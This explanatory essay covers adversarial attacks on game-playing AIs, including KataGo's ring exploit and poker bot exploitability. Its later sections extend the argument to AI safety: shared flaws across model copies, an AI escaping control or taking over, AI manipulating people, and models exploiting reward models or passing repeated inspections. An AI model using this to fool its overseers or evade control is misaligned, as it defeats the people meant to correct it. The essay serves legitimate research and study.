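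The simplest explanation may be that nobody has tried hard enough. No published attempt in chess matches the scale of the cyclic adversary's training. Stockfish and Leela are both free to download, and their code is public. Leela at a low number of nodes would be the natural first target, because it is the closest in design to KataGo and the consistency tests found many more errors at low node counts. The attacker could then raise the number of nodes in stages, as Wang and colleagues did, and see whether the adversary still won or only drew.

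## Can a program be trained so that studying it does not help?

Studying a program helps an opponent only if the program makes mistakes the opponent can exploit. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy makes none, so even a best response gains nothing, and its owner could safely publish it or let anyone train against a frozen copy. No Go program is known to play close to an equilibrium. Researchers have come very close in one form of poker and have measured how far other poker programs fall short.

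### Why poker needs secrecy and Go does not

Suppose a poker pot holds two chips, and a player is equally likely to have a winning or a losing hand. The player can bet two chips or check, which means betting nothing. The opponent can't see the hand. If the player bets, the opponent can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the bet, in which case the better hand wins everything. The player always bets a winning hand. The table shows the opponent's average gain in chips if the player also bluffs by betting some losing hands.

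| Losing hands that the player bets | Opponent always folds to a bet | Opponent always calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Half | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All | 0 | 1 |

A player who never bluffs, or always does, loses an extra half chip per hand to an opponent who notices. Bluffing with half of the losing hands limits the opponent to an average of 0.5 chips per hand, whether the opponent calls or folds. The opponent gains nothing from knowing this rate, as long as the player chooses at random which hands to bluff with. Brown and Sandholm write in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that the value of an action in poker depends on the probability of playing it.

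Go has no hidden information. A move that wins against every reply still wins if the opponent knows it is coming, so a perfect Go program could publish its move for every position without becoming easier to beat. The ring attack works because KataGo misjudges rings, not because its moves are predictable. Randomising KataGo's moves would stop an opponent from replaying an old win move for move, but a program that chooses at random among moves that all ignore the ring will still lose the ring.

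### How poker programs approach an equilibrium

The main method in poker is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a form of self-play. For every action at every decision point, the program keeps a running total, called regret, of how much better that action would have done than the program's actual mix of actions. It then chooses among the actions with positive regret, in proportion to their totals.

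Suppose folding is worth 0 in some situation, calling 2 and raising 4, and the program starts by choosing each a third of the time. Its average is 2, so it adds −2 to the regret for folding, 0 for calling and +2 for raising. Next time it always raises. If the opponent then learns to respond well to raises, raising becomes worth less and the program shifts towards other actions. The strategy may keep changing, but its average over all the rounds approaches an equilibrium.

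KataGo also learns by self-play, but it rarely tries attacks that its network rates as pointless. Basic CFR evaluates every action, including those it currently rates as bad, so it would not overlook a capture for that reason. But it has to store a number for every action at every decision point, which is impossible in Go.

Training such a program was barely possible in heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player poker game with fixed bet sizes. Each player has two private cards, and the players bet in four rounds as five shared cards appear. The game has about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> decision points. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) used CFR+, a faster variant of counterfactual regret minimization, in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, an extended version of their 2015 article. CFR+ never lets a regret fall below zero, so the program returns to a neglected action as soon as it proves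 useful. The computation ran for 68.5 days on 200 machines, and the resulting program, Cepheus, fills about 11 terabytes.

Its exploitability is 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb). For comparison, folding every hand costs 750 mbb. Bowling and colleagues call the game essentially solved because nobody could reliably detect such a small edge. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so over that lifetime an opponent has a one-in-twenty chance of being unlucky by at least

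$$1.64 \times \frac{5}{\sqrt{61{,}320{,}000}} \approx 0.00105$$

big blinds per hand. That is slightly more than Cepheus's exploitability, so even a perfect exploiter might finish behind.

The game is small enough that researchers could also compute exact best responses to most of the older programs, and they could play those programs against Cepheus.

| Program | Loss to a best response (mbb) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb) |
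|---|---|---|
| Polaris, 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean, 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean, 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR, 2012 | 37 | 9 |

Games against a nearly perfect opponent reveal little about how exploitable a program is, because such an opponent does not adapt its play to exploit mistakes. Polaris narrowly beat professionals in 2008, but a best response would have won more than ten times as much from it as the nearly perfect Cepheus did. Hyperborean's 2009 version did slightly better than Polaris against Cepheus but was almost twice as exploitable.

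### The holes in no-limit programs

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their chips. This raises the number of decision points to about 10<sup>160</sup>, so programs solve a smaller version of the game that treats similar hands as identical and includes only a few bet sizes. By 2016, the top three programs in the main annual competition were within 24 mbb of one another, and computing an exact best response to any of them was impractical.

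*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced a substitute that needs little computation, called local best response. The attacker looks up how the program would act with each of the 1,326 possible private hands, then uses the program's actual bets to calculate how likely it is to hold each one. The attacker picks the action that would earn the most if neither side bet again. Looking up the program's responses requires gray-box access, which an opponent at a real table would not have. Because the attacker plays legal poker, its winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

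They tested four competition programs, including the second- and third-placed ones from 2016. Each could be exploited for more than 3,180 mbb per hand, over four times what a player loses by folding every hand. The attacker beat Slumbot by about 4,020 mbb per hand, far more than Timbers and colleagues' later general method did. Slumbot had beaten another program, Act1, in the competition, but Act1 was harder to exploit.

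Most of the programs' losses came from treating different hands as identical. The attacker did nearly as well using bet sizes that the programs had already considered. But a program that distinguished every hand had to consider fewer bet sizes, and the attacker beat it by 2,403 mbb using sizes it had not considered. When both sides used only the sizes it had considered, the attacker lost 536 mbb even though an exact best response would have won 90 mbb, so a failed attack is weak evidence that a program is safe.

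### How Libratus repaired itself overnight

Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus played 120,000 hands of no-limit hold'em against four top professionals in January 2017. It started from a "blueprint", a strategy precomputed for a simplified version of the game. In the later betting rounds, it recalculated its strategy during the hand, using the exact cards and the opponent's actual bet.

Recalculating can create new weaknesses if the program assumes that its opponent has been following the blueprint. In one small version of poker, a method that relied on this assumption raised exploitability from 41 to 397 mbb. A safer method ensures that, by the program's estimates, an opponent gains nothing by departing from the blueprint, whatever hand they hold. It lowered exploitability to about 10 mbb. In another small game, recalculating after unexpected bet sizes, instead of rounding them to familiar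 ones, cut exploitability from 1,465 to 119 mbb.

Libratus still rounded most unexpected bets in the first two rounds. Rounding a bet of $101 to $100 does little harm, but rounding $150 can lead to a poor reply. The professionals had 20 days to look for sizes that Libratus handled badly. Each night, the program selected some of their first-round bet sizes, based on how often they had used them and how far each was from sizes it already covered, and calculated replies. By morning, it added the sizes whose calculations had converged.

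A program can also respond by looking for its opponents' mistakes, but this usually makes the program itself exploitable. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program always plays the move that beats whatever its opponent has played most. The opponent can play rock ten times, wait for the program to switch to paper, and start playing scissors. Libratus mostly avoided this problem. It used the professionals' bets to decide where to improve, but calculated replies that were meant to work against any opponent.

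Libratus beat the professionals by 147 mbb, but the match doesn't show how much the nightly repairs helped, because no version played without them. Brown and Sandholm calculated exploitability only in smaller games, so the result doesn't rule out large weaknesses that the four professionals failed to find in 20 days.

### Training against many opponents

For games too large for CFR, researchers try to make self-play more varied. In policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the program keeps a collection of strategies, finds the equilibrium mixture among them, trains an approximate best response to that mixture, and adds the response to the collection. In rock-paper-scissors, if the collection contains only rock, the best response is paper. The equilibrium mixture of rock and paper is all paper, so the program adds scissors next. With all three, the equilibrium mixture is a third of each, and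 no response can beat it on average.

In Go, this process could in principle find the ring attack as a best response and train the program to counter it. Tseng and colleagues suggest PSRO as a possible defence but did not try it. The amount of computing would be a problem, because each best response in Go is a new adversary. Training a hundred adversaries, each with as much computing as the original cyclic-adversary, would take about 14 times as much as training KataGo did. Adapting old adversaries would take less. Nobody appears to have trained a fresh adversary against a PSRO program in a game as large as Go.

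DeepMind's later work on AlphaStar used a league of StarCraft II programs, some of which, called exploiters, trained only to beat the current main program. The league kept frozen copies of its members so the main program had to keep beating old attacks as well as new ones. This brings something like victim-play into normal training. But the main program can learn from exploiters only about the weaknesses they find, and MaNa beat an early version that had also trained in a league. The exploiters are not an independent test of the final program, because it trained against them. DeepMind has not released that program, so outside researchers cannot run one.

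In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) tested a defended program in two small games. They trained it against a population of opponents that differed only in their random starting weights, then froze it and attacked it with a new adversary.

In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. Programs trained by ordinary self-play for 25 million steps lost to adversaries that had trained for fewer than 15 million on average. An adversary needed almost twice as many steps to beat a program that had been trained with 80 opponents as a defence. But each opponent trained for as long as the main program, so this defence used 81 times as much computing as self-play, and adversaries that kept training eventually beat the defended programs. The comparison is also less clear because some self-play programs were hard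 to attack too, and adversaries trained against self-play programs often got worse after about 20 million steps.

The defence worked better in Simple Push, a two-player game in which the defender knows which of two landmarks is the target and the aggressor has to guess by watching. Czempin and Gleave found no successful attack until they let the players exchange meaningless signals, which a perfect player would ignore. An adversary playing the defender could then confuse the aggressor. Training the aggressor against two opponents largely prevented this. An adversary then had to train for at least as many steps as the aggressor had, and using 16 opponents gave no clear further benefit.

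Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed may depend on how many broadly different plans a game allows rather than on how many positions it has. That would be encouraging for Go, but Go allows many plans, and nobody knows how many opponents it would take to produce a ring attack. Opponents that differ only in their starting weights might all learn to play similarly.

DeepMind's DeepNash takes another approach to Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the ranks of each other's pieces. Its training penalises both players for straying too far from a reference strategy. This helps self-play settle on a strategy instead of cycling, and that strategy becomes the next reference. Repeating the process leads towards an equilibrium without a separate population of opponents. Tseng and colleagues note that Stratego's game tree is 10<sup>175</sup> times larger than Go's,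 so size alone does not rule out methods that aim for an equilibrium. But DeepNash uses a neural network to approximate the process, and strong results against people do not measure how close it came to an equilibrium. No one appears to have published an adversary trained against it.

### Programs that do not stay frozen

An attacker who trains against a frozen copy relies on the real opponent playing the same way. Tseng and colleagues mention updating a program while people are trying to exploit it, though they did not test this either. Judging by their figures, it could help. In their nine rounds of attack and defence, training the victim to defend against a known attack took about 31 GPU-days per round, while finding the next attack took about 568. If the work were split perfectly across 100 GPUs, the defender would need about seven and a half hours and the attacker almost six days.

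A real defender would be worse off than these figures suggest. Tseng and colleagues' victim programs could play as many games as they needed against the adversary itself, while a developer might have only records of lost games. The developer could start training games from positions in those records, as KataGo's developers do with ring positions. But updating the program would come too late for the first games an attacker wins, and an old attack might still work with small changes.

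Another defence is to notice that an opponent is probing the program. An adversary that learns by playing a program online would lose thousands of games while making moves that no ordinary player would choose. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (2024) that such attacks may be easy to detect. The operator could then block the account, or give the program more time to search. Czempin and Gleave suggest limiting how often anyone can query the program, so that training an adversary takes too long.

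None of this protects a program that people can download. An attacker can train privately against their own copy of KataGo and wait until the attack works before playing the real opponent. A person can also learn the attack from published games, as Kellin Pelrine did, without probing the program. The operator would then have to recognise the attack during the game, which is difficult when the program misjudges the position the attacker is building.

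### Provable defences

*PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that retraining a program against one adversary after another can fail to settle, even in simple two-player zero-sum games. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a program that learns to beat rock becomes vulnerable to scissors, and retraining it to beat scissors makes it vulnerable to paper. In the paper's tests, programs trained this way remained vulnerable to new attacks.

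Guo and colleagues' method, PATROL, trains both players towards an equilibrium, which would protect them even against adversaries nobody has thought of yet. They prove that the training approaches such an equilibrium. They also report that players trained this way resisted existing attacks better than players trained by self-play in several games, including simulated robot contests and StarCraft II.

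The proof applies to training that continues indefinitely, and it does not establish how exploitable a program is when its developers stop. A program can be close to an equilibrium in most situations while losing badly in a few. KataGo would be a demanding test, because ordinary games gave almost no sign of its weakness. Nobody appears to have applied PATROL to a Go program of that strength.

The guarantee also covers only two players with opposed interests, so it does not apply to attacks by a third party. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained adversaries that have no part in the victim's task but act in ways that disrupt it, as another car on the road might. These adversaries reduced the victims' win rates by 87% to 96% on four StarCraft II maps. Peng and colleagues also tested PATROL against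 these attacks and concluded that its two-player, zero-sum basis limits its protection.

### Adversaries in cooperative games

When two players share a goal, an adversary can ruin the result by refusing to help. Suppose two partners each choose left or right, and both earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. One of them can also quit, in which case both lose 1. An adversary in that role that wants its partner to do badly will always quit. Nothing the partner chooses would help, so it learns nothing from the attack.

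Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, require the adversary's behaviour to be a best response to at least one possible partner. This rules out quitting but still allows the adversary to go right when the victim always goes left, so the victim can learn that always going left is a weakness. If the victim chooses left and right equally often, it earns at least 0.5 on average with any adversary that meets the requirement.

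To enforce this in larger games, Lauffer and colleagues give the adversary a separate training partner called a manipulator, which they discard after training. The adversary learns only to maximize its reward when playing with the manipulator. The manipulator adjusts its play so that the habits the adversary picks up will clash with the victim's.

They tried this on a program for Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The program scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with the new adversary. Its play relied on both cooks circling the kitchen clockwise, but the adversary went counterclockwise, so they blocked each other. Like the ring attack, this exposes a habit that self-play never tested because both copies shared it.

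The method can also train programs to be more robust. In a small coin-collecting game, Lauffer and colleagues froze several trained programs and attacked each with new adversaries. A program trained by self-play fell from 0.98 in training to 0.16 under the more damaging of two such attacks. One program trained with their method fell only from 0.93 to 0.84, but another fell from 0.98 to 0.25. In a zero-sum game such as Go, the extra requirement changes nothing, because the adversary already gains by beating the victim.

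## When can a weaker side win by studying a stronger opponent?

The weaker players who beat KataGo, OpenAI Five and Rybka did so through preparation or repeated play. The same approach should work against any stronger opponent that meets four conditions:

1. The opponent has a flaw that a weaker player can exploit.
2. The weaker side can run a copy of the opponent, or play against it, many times.
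3. The opponent does not change in the meantime.
4. The opponent in the game that counts has the same flaw as the one the weaker side studied.

When all four hold, the weaker side can lose thousands of practice games, keep whatever works, and use it when winning matters.

The first condition fails only when the opponent plays perfectly or nearly so. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a research agenda from FAR AI, gives tic-tac-toe as an example of a game that a program can play without leaving anything to exploit. Go is far too complex for that, but people disagreed about whether an attacker could find a usable flaw. In the comments on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a LessWrong post about the attack, one of the researchers recalls that about half of the people who advised him at the start thought he was extremely unlikely to find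 a flaw, while the other half thought that flaws obviously existed and that demonstrating one was pointless.

### How far the conditions held in each game

| Program | Access | Attempts | Did it change? | Who found the flaw | Repaired? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo (Go) | Attackers ran their own copy | About a million training games | No | A trained adversary, whose method people then copied | Known attacks only, as of May 2024 |
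| OpenAI Five (Dota 2) | Public games over four days | 7,257 games | No | Human teams, one of which won ten in a row | No, OpenAI retired it |
| Rybka (chess) | Online games | Many fast games | It kept making the same mistakes | Nakamura and other strong players | Later engines are much harder to beat |
| Libratus (poker) | A 20-day match | 120,000 hands | Yes, every night | Four professionals | Yes, up to three weaknesses a night |

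KataGo met the conditions most fully, but ordinary use had not revealed its weaknesses. Wang and colleagues point out that enthusiasts and professionals had been playing against KataGo and analysing games with it since 2019. As far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited either weakness before they did. A large number of games is therefore not enough to reveal such weaknesses if everyone is trying to play well in the usual way.

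The Dota players had far fewer attempts than the table suggests. Teams played an average of 2.3 games each, based on totals from Berner and colleagues, so most could learn little from their own games and had to rely on what other players reported.

The simplest example of the fourth condition comes from chess. When an engine maker found a killer line against one copy of a rival's program, the line also worked against other copies with the same opening book.

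Libratus is the only program in the table that changed during the contest. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* reports that each night's repairs covered the three most important weaknesses its professional opponents had exploited that day. Those opponents had good reason to expect a win. According to *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017), two of them, Jason Les and Dong Kim, had been on the team that decisively beat an earlier program, Claudico, two years before.

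The professionals also analysed their games every night but never found a strategy that won consistently, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold*. Kim said that most human players use one or two bet sizes, while Libratus used perhaps 10 or 15. Its developers had made it vary those sizes from hand to hand, so the professionals rarely faced exactly the same play twice.

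The match fits the idea that a changing opponent is harder to study, but Libratus was also a much better program than Claudico, which could explain the result.

### One flaw in a thousand copies

The published win rates for the original cyclic-adversary give a rough idea of how much the fourth condition matters. Suppose it plays 1,000 games against each of three programs, all at superhuman settings. One is the defended KataGo it trained against, which uses 4,096 visits per move.

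| Opponents | Adversary's win rate | Expected wins in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies of the defended KataGo | 95.7% | 957 |
| Identical copies of Leela Zero | 6.1% | 61 |
| Identical copies of ELF OpenGo | 3.5% | 35 |
| An equal mixture of the three | 35.1% | 351 |

Someone who relied on 1,000 copies of KataGo would lose nearly all the games at once. Someone who used the mixture would win about two-thirds of them, even though every program in it misjudges rings. The mixture helps most when the attacker has to win a majority of the games. If one win is enough, even Leela Zero's owner has reason to worry. In ten games, the adversary's chance of winning at least one would be

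$$1 - (1 - 0.061)^{10} \approx 0.47$$

A person who understood the attack would do far better than the adversary against the mixture. Kellin Pelrine won six of his nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, a rate of about 667 wins in 1,000. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 300 to 925 wins, and even the low end is almost five times the adversary's 61.

A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs*, who describes himself as an experienced Go player, explains why the adversary does better against KataGo than against other programs. While the adversary is setting up a ring, its victim may have many moves that would spoil the plan by accident. The adversary has learned which of these KataGo tends not to play, so it can leave them available. Another program also misses the danger, but it may happen to play one of those moves. Even after reaching a winning position, the adversary often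 makes mistakes, and it never learns to avoid them because KataGo fails to punish them.

According to the same commenter, most people are worse than the adversary at getting a particular program into the trap, because they have practised less against it. But they try to leave fewer ways for any opponent to spoil the plan, and once they are winning they usually close off every escape, so their attack depends less on how one program plays.

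How closely an opponent must match the frozen copy depends on the attacker. The adversary needed an opponent that had KataGo's flaw and tended to choose the same moves, while Pelrine needed only the flaw.

### The argument that many identical copies are vulnerable

The Go results suggest that people might not be helpless against an AI much more capable than they are. Copies of an AI model have the same weights, and so presumably the same flaws. If people could experiment on one copy in private, they might find a way to make it fail, then use the same method against all the others. Tricking one human soldier does not defeat an army, because the others may be warier or may hear about the trick, but identical copies would vary less.

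Future AI systems may well be this similar. In a passage reproduced by the risk database PromptRiskDB, Hammond and colleagues (2025) expect many AI agents to run on a few similar models if current trends continue, because only well-funded developers can afford to train them.

Ordinary error rates are misleading when an attacker can choose the inputs. *A Research Agenda* (2019) explains that developers usually test a model on examples drawn independently of one another. But an attacker who finds one input the model gets wrong can send it repeatedly, so a model that is right 99% of the time in the test may then be wrong every time. A 2025 opinion piece from the University of Edinburgh gave the example of a little graffiti on a road sign that fools a driverless car. Other cars with the same software would probably misread that sign too.

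Adding more copies as reviewers may not help. Suppose that three reviewers each miss 5% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same error with a probability of

$$0.05^3 = 0.000125$$

or one in 8,000. If all three are copies of one model and miss exactly the same errors, the figure stays at one in 20, and an attacker can deliberately choose an error from that group. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that people overseeing such a system could easily mistake a shared failure for agreement. Every copy would report the same conclusion with high confidence.

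People may also find future models easier to study than KataGo, which outputs only moves and numbers. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how human Go players have improved since AlphaGo by learning from its unconventional play, and notes that some models can now explain their actions in English. These explanations should help people learn a model's strengths, but they may help less with its flaws, because a model could give a sensible-sounding explanation of a position it misjudges. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 99% for most of the games it lost.

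PromptRiskDB's *Foundationality May Cause Correlated Failures* quotes a passage suggesting that agents built from the same components may cooperate more easily. A weaker side could then face opponents that fail together but also coordinate unusually well.

### How a stronger side could protect itself

Developers can easily update identical copies of a model together. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares shutting down and updating a misbehaving model to recalling a faulty car. KataGo's developers could easily block a known attack, but researchers kept finding new ones. A developer also has to learn about an attack before it does serious harm. Even then, CSET's *Securing AI* notes that vendors may be unable or unwilling to repair machine-learning systems.

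The comparison with a recall assumes that people control the model. If they do, they have less need to find an exploit, because they can switch the model off. An AI that had escaped their control would have to find and repair its own flaws. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that AIs could come to outsmart people and that a takeover might then be hard to prevent. Such an AI might also be good at looking for flaws in itself.

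*A Research Agenda* recommends models that change each time they run, so that an input that worked once may not work again. CSET notes that models which adapt to individual users may not all have the same flaw. In Go, however, differences in style protected programs much better against the adversarial program than against Kellin Pelrine, a human player who had learned its attack. Programs from several separate projects misjudged rings of stones despite their different styles. To stop someone who understands the attack, models would have to differ in how they judge the position, and their developers may not know which differences matter.

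An owner can keep a model private and watch for probing, but Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could develop a method on a public program and then use it on a private one. They list Tencent's unreleased FineArt among the programs that people have beaten with the ring attack. The attackers did not need to run FineArt because a public program with the same flaw was available. An entirely new kind of AI might have no similar public program.

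The weaker side may have fewer chances in a real conflict, since a war or an attempted takeover may happen only once. Practice can replace real attempts, as it did for the cyclic-adversary, but only because its practice games had the same board, rules and opponent as the real ones. Against Leela Zero, which differed only in the moves it tended to choose, the adversary lost most of its advantage. People preparing for a real conflict would have to guess at much more than their opponent's likely moves. CSET describes exploits against machine-learning systems in general as brittle, with high failure rates.

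A game also restricts what the stronger side can do. KataGo can only place a stone or pass. It cannot leave the game, ask for advice or stop the attacker from practising. A more general AI could do all of these, so even a reliable way to make it fail at one task might not be enough to defeat it.

Training the cyclic-adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo, and the pass attack took only 0.13%. There is no strong reason to expect the 14% figure to hold for other systems, since a more complex system might have flaws that are easier or harder to find. If it did hold, finding an exploit in a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $140 million, which would exclude most attackers but not governments or rival companies.

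The search can also fail. After blocking the pass attack, the researchers made so little progress with the next adversary that they considered cancelling its training. They left it running because they had some unused GPUs, and its win rate rose suddenly a few days later. With fewer GPUs, they might have stopped early and concluded that KataGo was secure. But an attacker needs only one successful search, however many copies of the AI there are, and people who learn the method from published games need almost no resources.

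A stronger opponent can also look for flaws in a weaker one. The FAR AI agenda mentions cult members who have lost their possessions, their liberty and even their lives through manipulation, although humans evolved among other people who tried to deceive them. It suggests that people may have weaknesses like those of neural networks, but that human weaknesses are harder to find because experiments on humans are expensive. An AI that talked to millions of people would have many opportunities to experiment.

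People meet the last two conditions less well than KataGo does. They learn from being tricked, warn one another, and differ in what fools them. Nobody can reset a person to the start of a conversation and try again a million times. But an AI much more capable than people might need far fewer attempts, and a trick that works on only some people could still be very damaging.

Together, these replies suggest that the weaker side has a real but unreliable chance of winning. The Go results are good evidence that an opponent's general strength does not guarantee its safety, but much weaker evidence that people could find a usable flaw in time, especially in an AI that was trying to stop them.

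### When the exploited system is the overseer

In the FAR AI agenda, the Go researchers worry about nearly the opposite case, where the flawed system is one that people rely on to keep another AI safe.

Developers often train a model by having people rate its outputs and training a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings. They then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores more highly. If the reward model wrongly gives high scores to some kinds of bad output, the first model can learn to produce them.

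Training a model against a reward model meets the four conditions well. The reward model has flaws because it learned from a limited number of ratings. Training can query it as often as necessary, and it stays fixed between updates. The exploit does not have to work on any other model, because the model that gives the scores is also the one under attack. The model being trained does not need to be intelligent or hostile, because the training process itself searches for higher scores. The adversary that beat KataGo likewise needed no initial skill, since it began with random weights.

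The agenda's first example is reward models for language, which have given high scores to gibberish. Developers therefore add a penalty that stops the main model from moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Human judges can make similar mistakes. In the agenda's second example, a simulated robot learned to look as if it was grasping an object when it wasn't.

The danger depends on how developers use the helper. The agenda rates the risk of exploitation as high when the helper's scores directly train the main model. It rates the risk as low to medium when the helper only inspects the finished model, because nothing rewards the main model for fooling it. But developers are unlikely to abandon an expensive model after one failed inspection. They will probably change something and try again. Suppose that a faulty model has a 5% chance of passing each time and that none of the changes removes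 the fault. Over 20 inspections, the chance that it passes at least once is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

An inspection that seems strict can therefore become weak through repetition.

Recent statements mostly support the view that AI systems remain exploitable. Tseng and colleagues argued in the January 2025 version of their paper that if researchers can't make strongly superhuman Go programs robust, achieving robustness will probably be even harder in open-ended, real-world uses. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, warns that attackers can construct inputs that make an AI system produce the results they want. Language-model defences still fail against determined experts who adapt their attacks, although AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* reports that ordinary users now find them much harder to break.

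The agenda's guess in 2023 was a 20% chance of solving the problem before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance of solving it only afterwards, and a 35% chance of never solving it. "Solving" here means that attackers cannot in practice cause a catastrophe, though smaller failures may still happen. The hope for a later solution comes partly from cryptography, where codebreakers defeated one cipher after another for decades, but the standard that the United States adopted in 2001 has withstood intense study.

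Whether flawed helpers are dangerous is more disputed. One commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs* argues that training with human ratings already tolerates them well. When the main model exploits a flaw in the reward model, people rate the bad outputs poorly, and the reward model learns from the new ratings. On this view, the flaws increase the number of human ratings developers need but pose no special danger.

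Adam Gleave largely accepts this for the simple case. He thinks that, at worst, the main model would jump from one exploit to the next and become useless, which is probably not very dangerous. But he expects the number of ratings needed could grow very quickly on harder tasks. He also thinks the argument fails when the outputs are too complex for people to judge, because people would need AI help to produce the ratings, and the helper might have the same kind of flaw. The commenter believes a version of the argument still works in that case.

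The nine rounds of attack and defence in Go partly support each side. After every round, the victim learned to beat the latest adversary, much as the commenter would expect, but a new adversary could still exploit the final victim. The victim was also easy to correct in Go, because the rules always determined who had won. Gleave is mainly concerned with tasks that have no such reliable score.
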